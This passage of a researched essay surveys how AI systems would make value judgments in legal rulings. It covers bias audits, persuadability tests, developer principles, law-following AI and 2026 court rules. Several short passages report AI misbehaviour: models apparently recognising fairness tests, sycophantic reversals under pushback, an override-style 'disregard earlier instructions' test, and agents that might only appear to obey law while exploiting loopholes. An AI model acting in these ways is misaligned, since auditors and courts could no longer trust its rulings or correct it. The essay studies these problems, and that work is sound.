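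Tam also looked at the numbers inside the network as it processed each prompt. Tam had previously used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to identify a pattern in these numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. After post-training, the prompts' scores on this pattern fell within a range less than a quarter as wide as before. But the pattern was still there, and artificially strengthening it could make the model write partisan text again. Tam concludes that post-training had disconnected the pattern from the model's answers without removing it. The evidence comes from one small model released in 2024. Tam also derived the pattern from the post-trained version, so the earlier version's scores can't be read as left or right.

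Tam uses this to explain conflicting findings in the research. Models tend to lean left on questionnaires that make them agree or disagree, but often give balanced answers to open-ended prompts because they hedge when allowed to. A ruling is much more like the questionnaire, so training a model to be balanced in conversation may have little influence on how it decides the baker's case.

### What developers write down

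Developers also publish principles that they use to train their models. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic generally favors good judgment over strict rules, much as a legislature might choose a standard over a rule. On contested moral and political questions, Anthropic asks Claude by default to give balanced information in neutral terms and not to volunteer opinions, but not to pretend that clear evidence is uncertain. Anthropic compares this role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant.

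The comparison suits a judge who is asked about abortion at a dinner party, but in court the same judge has to decide the question, and advice about reticence doesn't help. The constitution gives more guidance on its own interpretation. Where its meaning is unclear, Claude is meant to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given its text, its stated reasons and Anthropic's broader intentions. This is close to Dworkin's view of legal interpretation, and a strict textualist would reject it. Claude might apply the same approach to statutes, which would turn a company's instructions for reading its own document into a position on how to read the law, but this would need testing.

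OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Under the 2025 versions, models should take an objective point of view by default. Where opinions on a moral question vary, they should explain the relevant laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance, but they should say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. They should also comply with applicable laws.

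These instructions are easy to follow until the law or the right is itself in dispute. Almost everyone agrees that slavery violates a fundamental right, but there is no such agreement about the death penalty. Most European states have bound themselves by treaty never to use it, while a number of American states still carry it out, so a model has to choose whose understanding of human rights to apply before it can decide whether to stay neutral. An instruction to obey the law likewise doesn't settle a hard case, where what the law requires is disputed. In both documents, the company makes some value judgments openly and leaves many others to the model and the rest of its training.

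### Tilting a model on purpose

Anything that can bias a model by accident can also be used to bias it on purpose. A developer can choose which encyclopedia the model is trained on, as in the Grokipedia experiment, or collect ratings only from lawyers who represent landlords. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could be used to give a model a chosen set of values.

Changing a model's system prompt can also bias its rulings, and is far cheaper than training. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, and began publishing the prompts. Users noticed the change because the replies were so odd. A company that sells an AI tool for insurance disputes could add one sentence telling the model to read unclear terms as the drafter would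 have intended. This is ordinary advocacy if the tool helps an insurer's own lawyers, but in an AI arbitrator it would reverse the American rule that courts read unclear policies against the insurer. The parties might not notice, because each award could still look reasonable.

Anthropic and OpenAI let businesses adjust many of their models' defaults, within limits. There are good reasons for this. For example, a law school may want a model to argue only one side of a moot case. But the person who receives the answer usually can't see the adjustment.

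A judge who suspects that an AI tool is biased could try instructing it to correct the bias. Liu and colleagues tested something similar by telling versions of Llama 3.1 8B to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models with two stages of training, those that were neutral after both stages switched 58% of the answers at issue. Models that leaned Democratic throughout switched 14%, and those that leaned Republican throughout switched 2%. Models that ended up Democratic after a neutral first stage switched 39%, so the same instruction can have very different effects on two models with the same lean. If legal preferences work the same way, telling a drafting tool to be fair to tenants might correct a bias that its maker added late in training but do almost nothing about one that was there from the start.

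## Does the ruling change with who the parties are or how well they argue?

A tenant who loses before an AI system can rarely see its training data or system prompt, but an outsider can still test whether it treats some tenants worse than others. The tester changes one trait of the litigant, such as the tenant's sex, and compares the rulings, just as one could swap anti-abortion protesters for climate activists. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests for AI tools in Korean courts, defines demographic bias as output that varies systematically when only a protected attribute such as gender or nationality changes. Because the test compares two versions of the same case, nobody has to know the correct ruling.

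### Telling bias from chance

Suppose a tester submits the baker's late renewal 100 times with a female baker and 100 times with a male one. The system excuses the woman 46 times and the man 40 times, an effect of 6 percentage points in the woman's favour. The standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, is

√(0.46 × 0.54/100 + 0.40 × 0.60/100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere within about two standard errors of the measured one, from 8 points against the woman to 20 points in her favour, so the test has shown nothing yet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point effect, the tester needs about 1,060 runs of each version. A 3-point effect takes about four times as many.

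Even 1,060 runs would cover only one lease. It is better to run many cases, each in both versions. Suppose that 180 of 200 cases get the same ruling either way, while 16 go better for the woman and 4 go better for the man. The effect is again 6 points, (16 − 4)/200. If sex made no difference, the 20 changed rulings should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1.2% of the time. The share of rulings that changed (10%) measures inconsistency and their lean towards the woman measures bias, so a system can be very inconsistent without being biased.

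### A divorce in Brno

*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to divide the care of two children after a divorce. Czech law treats mothers and fathers alike. In the scenario, the parents, Adam and Eve, have similar salaries and a mortgaged flat in Brno, and one of them has a problem. The nine problems included depression, heroin use, secret debts, violence towards the children or the other parent, and moving the children to Prague without the other parent's consent. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, then repeated everything with the parents renamed Parent1 and Parent2.

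Eve took the parental leave and earns slightly less than Adam. In the neutral version, these facts apply to Parent2, so the fair comparisons are Adam with Parent1 and Eve with Parent2. The table shows the average share of care each model gave to the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 32% | 49% | 35% |
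| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 27% | 33% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 39% | 41% | 42% |

Using names instead of labels improved the mother's position relative to the father's by about 5 points with GPT-5 nano and Gemini, by 15 with Claude, and not at all with Llama.

Claude's result is doubtful. On five of the nine problems, Eve and Parent2 both averaged 36%, so the whole difference comes from the other four. In one of these, Claude gave a mother who regularly bruised her children 67% of their time, compared with 3% for Parent2 and 8% for Adam. A preference for mothers is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The software may sometimes have recorded the other parent's share by mistake. In the problem about violence against the other parent, Claude's figure for Eve was 68%. If that was Adam's share, hers was 32%, close to the 30% for Parent2.

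Gemini's answers about the move to Prague are easier to believe. Eve got 74% of the children's time after moving them, while Adam got 33% for doing the same. When neutral labels replaced the names, the figures were 65% and 42%, so the gap fell from 41 points to 23. The remaining gap may exist because Parent2, the label for Eve, had spent years caring for the children full-time, or because Gemini inferred that Parent2 was the mother. The names account for the other 18 points, but each figure comes from at most 20 runs, so the margin of error on that difference is at least 15 points. Harašta and colleagues did no significance tests and present their results as preliminary.

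Human judges lean the same way. Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Benevolent Sexism in Judges*, gave hundreds of sitting trial judges hypothetical cases that differed only in the litigants' gender. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, 56% of the judges allowed a mother to relocate and 42% allowed a father to. In a criminal case, they sentenced a man to an average of 14.2 months and a woman to 11.3. Andrea Miller tested 619 trial judges and 504 laypeople, according to the University of Illinois' *Study: Court rulings susceptible to gender bias* (2018). In her custody case, only 3% of the judges gave the father more time than the mother, and judges favoured the mother more than laypeople did, according to SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

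The models therefore probably inherited their bias towards mothers, though the training text could have passed on the public's stereotypes rather than the judges'. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 but only 64.5% in 2024. Those figures don't prove that the courts were biased, since many of the mothers may have been the children's main carers. But a model trained mostly on older cases could keep favouring mothers more than Czech judges now do.

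### Sixty-five features of a Chinese trial

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger audit, covering criminal sentencing in China. To build its benchmark, JudiFair, the researchers took 1,100 real judgments and rewrote the passages that revealed a particular feature, for example changing a male defendant to a female one. They covered 65 features, including the defendant's wealth, the judge's age and whether the trial was broadcast, which gave 177,100 versions of the facts. They left out cases where the feature was legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation is in a bribery case. They then had 16 models propose prison terms.

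With the models' temperature at zero, changing one feature changed the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average, though some of those changes were probably random even at that setting. To test for bias, Hu and colleagues made 96 comparisons per model. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of these would look significant even in an unbiased model, so the researchers calculated the probability of getting at least as many significant results as they found by chance alone. By this test, 14 of 15 models were biased. The calculation can overstate the evidence of bias because it treats the 96 comparisons as independent, although they draw on the same judgments.

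When a defendant's sex affected the sentence, models usually treated women more leniently, as Rachlinski and Wistrich's judges did. When household registration did, they tended to be harsher on people registered in rural areas, a pattern earlier research had also found in Chinese courts. The models whose sentences were closest to the real ones were also the most biased, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' prejudices along with their sentencing habits. But sexual orientation also affected some models' sentences, and Chinese judgments seldom mention it, so those models must have learned part of their bias elsewhere.

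Two of the features with the strongest effects were the level of the court and the restraints placed on the defendant before trial, such as detention. These effects are harder to call bias. Higher courts usually try more serious crimes, so the words "Intermediate Court" are some evidence of a serious offence. A model that adds prison time because of them is still making a mistake, since it has already been given the facts of the crime, but it is misusing evidence rather than showing prejudice against a group of people.

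Most of these models were small or medium-sized, and all are now old. Their predicted prison sentences were also off by about 65 months on average, so no court should have used them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the person's name to suggest a different race or gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. To test their method, they also added artificial disparities to some of the data. It reliably detected large disparities but could miss small ones.

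Part of the improvement could come from models recognising the test. When several identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When the models were asked what the request was for, 89% of their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran still found no significant difference when they hid the comparison by including applicants of varying quality, and only 2% of the answers then mentioned such a test. Models may also recognise a custody dispute between Adam and Eve as a test.

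A model can appear unbiased by declining to choose. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) asked a commercial model called Jev questions about people that the text did not give enough information to answer. Jev chose the "unknown" option 99.5% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned to the remaining options still leaned towards stereotypes. The bias could reappear in a ruling, as it could with chatbots that give balanced answers in conversation.

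### Conservative and liberal jurors

The decider's identity can matter as well as the parties'. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Cho-Ying Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 disputed American criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer checked them. GPT-5.4 also wrote profiles of 12 jurors, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. In one case, a woman's partner died of a single stab wound during a late-night fight. The partner had apparently sent her threats. Each juror either acquitted the defendant or chose a charge, and Wu scored the verdict's severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

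Strongly conservative jurors gave the most severe verdicts with every model, and strongly liberal ones usually gave the least severe. Jurors were also more lenient towards defendants whose background suggested that they shared the juror's politics. Research on human jurors has found both patterns. However, the models' instructions included the line "Your role background may affect your decision", which encouraged them to act out a stereotype. The results don't show how severe the models would be without a profile, or whether they exaggerate the difference between real conservatives and liberals. Still, a few lines about a juror's life and politics can change a verdict, whereas GPT-4o upheld the war crimes conviction under all five legal philosophies it was given.

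Wu also compared verdicts with and without a statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant, who might plead self-defence, ask for sympathy or express remorse. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same. Five models became more lenient on average and 15 became harsher. The average changes were small, from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3. Some simulated jurors accepted a justification they had not considered before, but others treated regret as an admission of guilt.

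Twelve American laypeople who judged 25 of the cases kept the same verdict 70% of the time and became harsher by 0.29 points on average. They also often took remorse as evidence of guilt. This supports Wu's claim that the models resemble human jurors, but on those 25 cases the models ranged from 0.50 points more lenient to 0.92 points harsher. Wu notes that some lawyers already rehearse trials before simulated juries. A lawyer who did this could reach opposite conclusions about whether a client should speak, depending on which model she used.

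Remorse seemed to help the defendant in the war crimes appeal, perhaps because the dispute there was purely legal. Wu's jurors, by contrast, were deciding what the defendant had done, and an apology can be evidence of that.

### What a better advocate is worth

How well the parties argue can also influence a ruling. Oisin Suttle of Maynooth University and David Lillis of University College Dublin measured this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They chose 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model set to do more or less reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side and chose a winner.

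Each advocate argued either side at random, so if the quality of argument made no difference, each should have won half the time. The researchers defined persuadability as the distance from that result:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the number of trials each advocate wins out of n. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. A judge that ignores the arguments scores 0, and one that always sides with the same advocate scores 0.5.

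Every judge model was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time. The table compares five of the judges on this and on two further tests, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro.

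| Judge model | Stronger advocate wins, most lopsided pairing | Winner changes when the order of the sides is reversed | Model abandons its own view after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

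GPT-5 nano has the lowest figure in the first column, but the other columns suggest that it could not tell the arguments apart. Reversing the order of the parties changed its choice of winner more than half the time, and it usually yielded when given only one side's arguments. Gemini's low figure is better evidence of independence because its answers were also stable in the other two tests.

Sensitivity to order is common in AI systems. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' tests, order changed from 0% to 73% of a model's choices. The order of evidence can also influence human jurors, so the weakness may not be entirely new. But even at 11%, the lowest rate among the 20 judges, the winner would depend on whose argument came first in about one hard case in nine.

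The conversational setting also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its view 11% of the time when a fresh prompt gave it the facts and an opposing argument, and 55% of the time when the prompt also included its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, and argue that hearing two opposed advocates largely removes the problem because there is no single user to please. The reversals Coan and Surden found on constitutional questions came in a one-sided exchange of this kind. A judge who pushes back on a chatbot's answer creates the same kind of exchange, even if both parties have filed excellent briefs.

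### When persuasion is a virtue

Courts have long held that a judge must hear both sides, which would be pointless if the arguments could not change her mind. A judge who can be persuaded may also decide better. If the baker's lawyer points out that New York courts sometimes excuse a late renewal, a judge who had not thought of this should take it into account. But if she sided with whichever lawyer wrote better, the baker could lose a strong case by hiring a lawyer who writes poorly.

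Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that the models responded to both legal content and style. They had a model argue against itself and gave one side a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. That side won more often in all eight match-ups, so content mattered. But its share of wins ranged from 51% to 68%, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. Since both sides had the same writing ability, the small advantage suggests that good legal points explain only part of the gap between strong and weak advocates.

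Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair on the same side of a case. Both rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently put GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so the models seem to react to something that trained people don't consider a weakness. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, which makes them a poor standard. Among the judge models, Alibaba's Qwen models favoured the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer, so an advocate who knew which model would decide could adjust the brief accordingly.

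Arguments based mainly on the text of the law also did better than those based mainly on its purpose. This could be a value judgment in favour of text, like the one in ChatGPT's advice about bicycles in the park. Suttle and Lillis warn that the cases could equally explain the result, because advocates tend to appeal to purpose when the text is against them.

They did not test human judges, so nobody yet knows whether a good advocate sways a model more easily than a judge. People can be swayed too, and Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that judges may see claimants without a lawyer as less competent and rule less favourably for them. AI could reduce that disadvantage. The strongest advocate in the experiment was a newer chatbot from the same company as the weakest, and a tenant can afford it far more easily than a leading barrister. When the advocates were similarly good, as Claude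 and Gemini were, neither had much of an advantage.

Parties with equal access to a good model would still be unequal in some respects. A landlord's lawyers could write hundreds of versions of a brief, submit each one to the model that will decide the case, and file the version that wins most often. The baker could do the same if she knew which model the court used and could pay for the runs. Lawyers have always studied their judges, but they cannot make a human judge decide the same case hundreds of times before the hearing.

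## Who should choose the values, and how could their effect be checked?

Even if an AI system ignored the parties' identities and the polish of their briefs, someone would still have to decide how much a missed deadline should matter. Taking that decision away from the judge only gives it to someone else. It could be made by the legislature that enacted the law, the judges who applied it in the past, the public today, the parties, the company that built the system, or the human judge in charge of the case.

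### Six sources of values

A system that followed the enacting legislature would read the statute, the committee reports and the debates, and estimate what the lawmakers would have wanted in a case they did not foresee. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that law in a republic has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, partly because an American bill has to pass two chambers with different electorates. But that legitimacy extends only to what the legislature enacted, and hard cases often arise because the statute doesn't address the question. The several hundred members who voted for it may have had no shared view on how to treat a late notice under a lease. Defenders can reply that today's legislature is free to amend the law if it dislikes a ruling. That reply may work for a famous civil rights case, but it is weaker for a dispute over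 a bakery's lease, because few legislators will ever hear about it.

Developers can give a model the values of past judges by training it on their decisions or having it search for similar cases. Similar cases then tend to get similar results, and the values have already been used to decide real disputes. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) stress the second advantage in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to build legal rules and methods into AI systems. But past decisions can also reflect prejudice. Chinese courts, for example, gave harsher sentences to people registered in rural areas. A developer could leave out discredited precedents, much as courts overrule them. Whoever decides which precedents to exclude is then choosing the values, though other people can at least read the list of exclusions and object.

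The values could come from the public, through surveys or organised discussions. Anthropic has tried this by asking members of the public to vote on principles for a model. The approach appeals because it gives the people who will live under the rulings a say in them. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, objects that a principle entered the resulting "collective constitution" only if a majority supported it, so the minority's views were left out. One remedy is to add principles that protect minorities, as national constitutions do. But today's majority can't be the only author of those principles, so public input has to be combined with another source of values.

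Parties to a contract can choose the values used to interpret it by naming an outlook, an AI system or both. If two companies want strict deadlines, enforcing them strictly harms nobody else. Consent means much less in a standard lease that the tenant never negotiated, and a criminal defendant doesn't consent at all. The law could partly address this problem by requiring both sides to agree again once a dispute has begun, when each knows what it is giving up.

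If nobody else supplies the values, they will come by default from the developer's training and written principles. A developer can test its choices on thousands of cases and correct a mistake for every user at once, which no court can do, but nobody elected the developer. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in early 2024 Google's Gemini depicted "1943 German soldiers" as racially diverse because Google had tried to make its pictures more varied. Critics took the result as a sign of the company's politics. Anyone could spot that mistake in a picture, but a slight preference for landlords across many rulings is much harder to see. Customers who dislike a company's values can buy from a competitor, but the customer is usually the court or arbitration provider, and a tenant whose case it handles has to accept its choice.

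Finally, the system could set out the arguments and leave the value judgment to the human judge. She can respond to something nobody anticipated, she signs the ruling, and the loser can appeal. The baker's future would still depend on which judge heard the case, though appeals reduce this problem. A busy judge might also adopt whatever the system's draft suggested. To reduce that risk, a court could have judges write down a provisional view before they open the AI analysis, although this would use up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

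### One late notice under four sources

The choice of source can decide a case. Suppose the baker's shop is in a state whose courts have never ruled on late renewals, and the only relevant statute requires them to keep commercial leases "certain and fair". The evidence in the table is invented, but a system might have to work with evidence of each kind.

| Source of values | Evidence | Result for the baker |
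|---|---|---|
| Enacting legislature | A committee report that stresses certainty for landlords and banks | She loses the shop |
| Past judges | Rulings in other states, including New York's of 1977, that excuse short delays | She stays at the agreed rent |
| The public today | A survey in which most people would let her stay but charge her more | She stays at a higher rent |
| The parties' agreement | A clause in the landlord's standard lease that requires strict deadlines | She loses the shop |

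None of these results depends on misreading the word "fair" or the date in the lease. The developer's values could lead to any of them, depending on the model, and New York's judges split four to three in 1977. Any source of values can fill a gap in the law only with a result that the law allows. In the survey's case, a court may have no power to write a new rent into the lease, however many people would like it to.

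### What should a system do when the law is unclear?

Kolt and colleagues treat the interpretive method as a design decision, in which a developer might choose a textualist or formalist approach or a purposivist one. They don't recommend a method. More specific proposals borrow from earlier debates among legal philosophers about hard cases.

Caputo compares how a language model is trained with Dworkin's account of judging. Pretraining corresponds roughly to the judge's search for readings that fit past decisions, because the model picks up the patterns in existing text. Post-training on written principles corresponds to choosing the reading that puts those decisions in the best moral light. Caputo admits the match is imperfect. Dworkin's judge rejects a reading that expresses no plausible principle of justice, while a model in pretraining takes in nearly everything.

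Developers currently give models principles such as "be fair", which leave the model to work out what fairness means. Models tend to reproduce the most common view in their training data. Caputo proposes ranking the principles and adding "meta-principles" for conflicts between them. One such meta-principle, taken from Dworkin, is that political decisions should mostly respect majority opinion, but not when serious constitutional rights are at stake. To make the principles more definite, people from varied backgrounds would decide concrete cases, and developers would train the model on those decisions.

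When the law is unclear, a system built this way would look for the answer that fits the decided cases and best serves the higher-ranked principle. If avoiding a ruinous loss ranked above certainty, the baker would keep her shop. The method is therefore only as definite as the ranking, and someone still has to decide whether losing a livelihood is serious enough to trigger a meta-principle about rights. Caputo also concedes that it is unclear how to put meta-principles into a model with current techniques. The proposal's main benefit may be that it puts the ranking in writing, so people can debate it.

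*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) relies more on cases than on high principles. It starts from Hart's view that judges use discretion in the penumbra of a word's meaning, where its application is doubtful. Each such decision becomes a precedent, and over time the precedents clarify how the word applies. The paper combines this with a point from Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, that people who disagree about principles can still agree on the result in a particular case. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement".

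The paper turns this into a procedure. A participant picks a principle she supports, and an LLM generates situations in which it might apply. She marks the applications that match what she meant. The organisers then look for cases where people who chose different principles reached the same result. For example, someone who cares most about keeping promises and someone who cares most about protecting livelihoods might both excuse a notice that was three days late because of a hospital stay, and both refuse one that was three months late. A model would treat these agreed cases as settled and decide new ones by analogy with them.

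This could work well for a notice that is ten days late, which lies between the two fixed points. It would help less when people still disagree about the case itself, and the paper acknowledges that disputes over higher values would remain difficult. The paper also warns that a model may mostly generate situations close to a word's usual meaning and miss the borderline cases that matter most. Unlike judges setting real precedent, the participants would decide without hearing from a landlord and a tenant who each had something to lose.

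Law-following AI addresses a different task, which is getting AI agents, especially those working for governments, to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to values chosen by developers because people largely agree on what the sources of law are, and because courts can settle disputes about the law. They leave open what an agent should do when the law is unclear. It could rely on its own legal reasoning, but it might then act on a radically unorthodox conclusion. They find it more intuitive to have the agent predict how a court would rule. In making that prediction, the agent must not count on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon. This approach would also fail for rules that bind the executive but are unlikely to come before a court.

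Predicting how courts would rule is a sensible way for an agent to check whether it may act, much as a lawyer does when advising a client. But it is a poor method for deciding cases. A judge on a state's highest court cannot settle the baker's appeal by predicting her own vote, and if she relies on a model's prediction of that vote, no one has considered whether the baker should win.

Scholars at a 2025 workshop asked whether a law-following agent should interpret laws by their text or their purpose, and how it should handle laws that divide benefits between consumers and corporations. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which reports their discussions, gives no answer but notes that designers will have to choose explicitly and be comfortable with machines applying the choice automatically on a large scale. Strict automatic compliance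 could also give force to rules that officials have seldom enforced, and people often resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support.

Widespread use of AI agents also makes each court more powerful. *Law-Following AI* raises the possibility that one trial judge's ruling, perhaps shaped by an idiosyncratic philosophy, could change the conduct of every such agent in the country. It suggests sending these disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. That would dilute any one judge's outlook, but the panel would still have to make the value judgment.

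Critics doubt that the agents would do more than appear to comply. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) questions whether developers can build lasting obedience to law into a model. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the risk that an AI told to maximize profit legally would find loopholes that humans cannot understand. Such an agent might follow the text of the law while defeating its purpose. A textualist might accept this as obedience but a purposivist would not, so whether the agent had obeyed could depend on a value judgment.

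### Measuring a system before a court uses it

*AI and the Law* proposes measuring AI rulings by their accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness, but each measure can miss a questionable value judgment. An accuracy test catches rulings that are far from an accepted baseline. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, the baseline was the average sentence given by 123 retired judges, but they sentenced offenders in only two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. A model that came close to that baseline might still sentence shoplifters far too harshly.

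Asking a model the same question several times reveals inconsistency, but misses unfairness that is the same every time. Changing a party's sex or nationality reveals bias against that group, though it wouldn't show that the model is harsh towards all tenants who pay late. Judging how persuasive the model's reasons are exposes an argument that doesn't support its conclusion. But because models write fluently, a persuasive opinion may also make readers less likely to question the values behind it.

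Bar-Ilan University's description of this research refers to sensitivity to how the prompt is worded. If that is what the measure captures, a low score is good, and a model that enforced every deadline, regardless of hardship or how the question was phrased, would easily pass.

The balance between values would need a separate test. An evaluator could keep the baker's lease the same and make her notice one day late, then three days, a month and a year, recording when the system stops excusing her. The evaluator could then repeat the series without the accident, or without the ovens. Where the ruling changes would show how much weight the system gives to each fact, and judges could take the same test for comparison. The test would also make it easy to identify a model that never changed its ruling. It can't show where the ruling ought to change, but it would give a court specific cutoffs to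 accept or reject.

According to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026), the researchers who measured how easily advocates sway AI judges argue that evaluators should also measure and disclose persuadability for any AI tool used in legal decisions. Persuadability scores need checking too, because GPT-5 nano's was misleadingly low.

Most of these tests examine the model by itself, but in court a person is usually in charge. The workshop report distinguishes between testing a model, the larger system around it, and a human who has access to it. The third is closest to court practice. Researchers could give the same case to two groups of judges, show only one group an AI draft, and compare the rulings. If the judges who saw the draft ruled much closer to it than the others did, human review would protect less than its supporters assume.

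### Checking an individual ruling

A judge could also put the same question to several models, which works well for catching slips. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of mistaking the date that matters in a dispute, and their mistakes are independent. At least three would make the mistake only about 5.8% of the time. If the models share training data and tend to err together, the figure could be as high as 20%.

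When AI models make value judgments, their disagreement is more informative than their agreement. For example, ChatGPT and Claude gave opposite answers about a governor moving into someone's home, which exposed a choice between the law's text and its purpose. If five models all side with the landlord, they may merely have learned from the same opinions. A majority vote among models would hide any disagreement, so the judge should read the dissenting answers.

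Disclosure would let the parties do some of this checking. A useful record would include the exact model version, the system prompt, the judge's questions, the documents supplied and every answer received. Recording every answer matters because someone could ask repeatedly and publish only the answer they wanted. If a model gives a certain answer only 10% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it at least once. In arbitration, providers could disclose the system's draft along with the final award, so the parties could see what the human arbitrator changed.

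If a prompt told the model to favour insurers, disclosing the prompt would expose that instruction, and the other side could run the question again without it. Disclosure would reveal much less about a bias acquired in training, because even a full copy of a model consists of numbers that nobody can read as a list of values. Disclosure also depends on the honesty of the person who makes the record. Some material, such as a child's medical history, has to stay confidential, which would prevent outsiders from repeating the test.

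If the parties agreed in advance on a model, sometimes called a model of record, neither side could shop for a favourable one after the dispute begins. The 96-point gap in Rizner's contract study shows how much this could matter. But a landlord may have tested several models before drafting the lease, and once he knows which model will be used, he can test his brief on it. The named version may also no longer be available when a ten-year lease comes up for renewal. A court could instead draw a model at random from an approved list after both sides had filed their briefs. That would make it harder to test a brief in advance, but it would also make the outcome harder to predict, and predictability was one reason to agree on a model.

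### Rules for courts in late 2026

On September 4, 2026, Quebec's courts, from the municipal level up to the Court of Appeal, announced common guidelines on generative AI that clearly separate helping a judge from judging. The guidelines, quoted in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), allow judges to use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do some administrative work, and to find information in specified sources. Judges may not use it for substantive legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome, or drafting those parts of a ruling. A judge who is in doubt should not use it.

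The wording is strict, but the Superior Court's press release, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), explains that the guidelines are recommendations. It is also difficult to separate finding information from characterising facts, which the guidelines reserve for the judge. A judge who asks a tool to find every email that mentions an employee's age is looking for information, but if she asks for every email that "appears discriminatory", as Judge Rodriguez of Texas suggested doing, the tool has to characterise facts. A judge in a hurry may see little difference between the two requests.

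Quebec's judges had tested AI before they set this limit. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 Superior Court judges, about 11% of the bench, volunteered to test nine AI agents for tasks such as translation, citation and legislative research, according to the Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project Report* (2026). The pilot's rules already excluded automated legal reasoning. In September the courts still had no approved, secure tool of their own, and the guidelines were written largely for that situation.

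The European Union has gone further by passing a law, but its most relevant duties have not yet taken effect. The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The category also covers similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, but not purely administrative tools. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act's preamble adds that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

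These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 for this category, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The regulation has been in force since July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It also gives developers a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect certain biases, which should make it easier to test for unequal treatment. But the Act's rules on biased data are mainly about discrimination and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a system that favored strict deadlines over leniency could probably satisfy those rules if it treated every tenant the same way.

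International guidance takes a similar approach. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts guarantee access to a human judge and state that AI output is never binding. UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals, published in December 2025, are voluntary and also call for human oversight, transparency and a way to contest decisions. Ireland's Judicial Council cautions judges against relying on AI for legal analysis, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*. Nearly all of these rules specify who must make the decision, but they give judges much less guidance on which values to watch for in the material an AI system gives them.

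### Should the judgment stay human?

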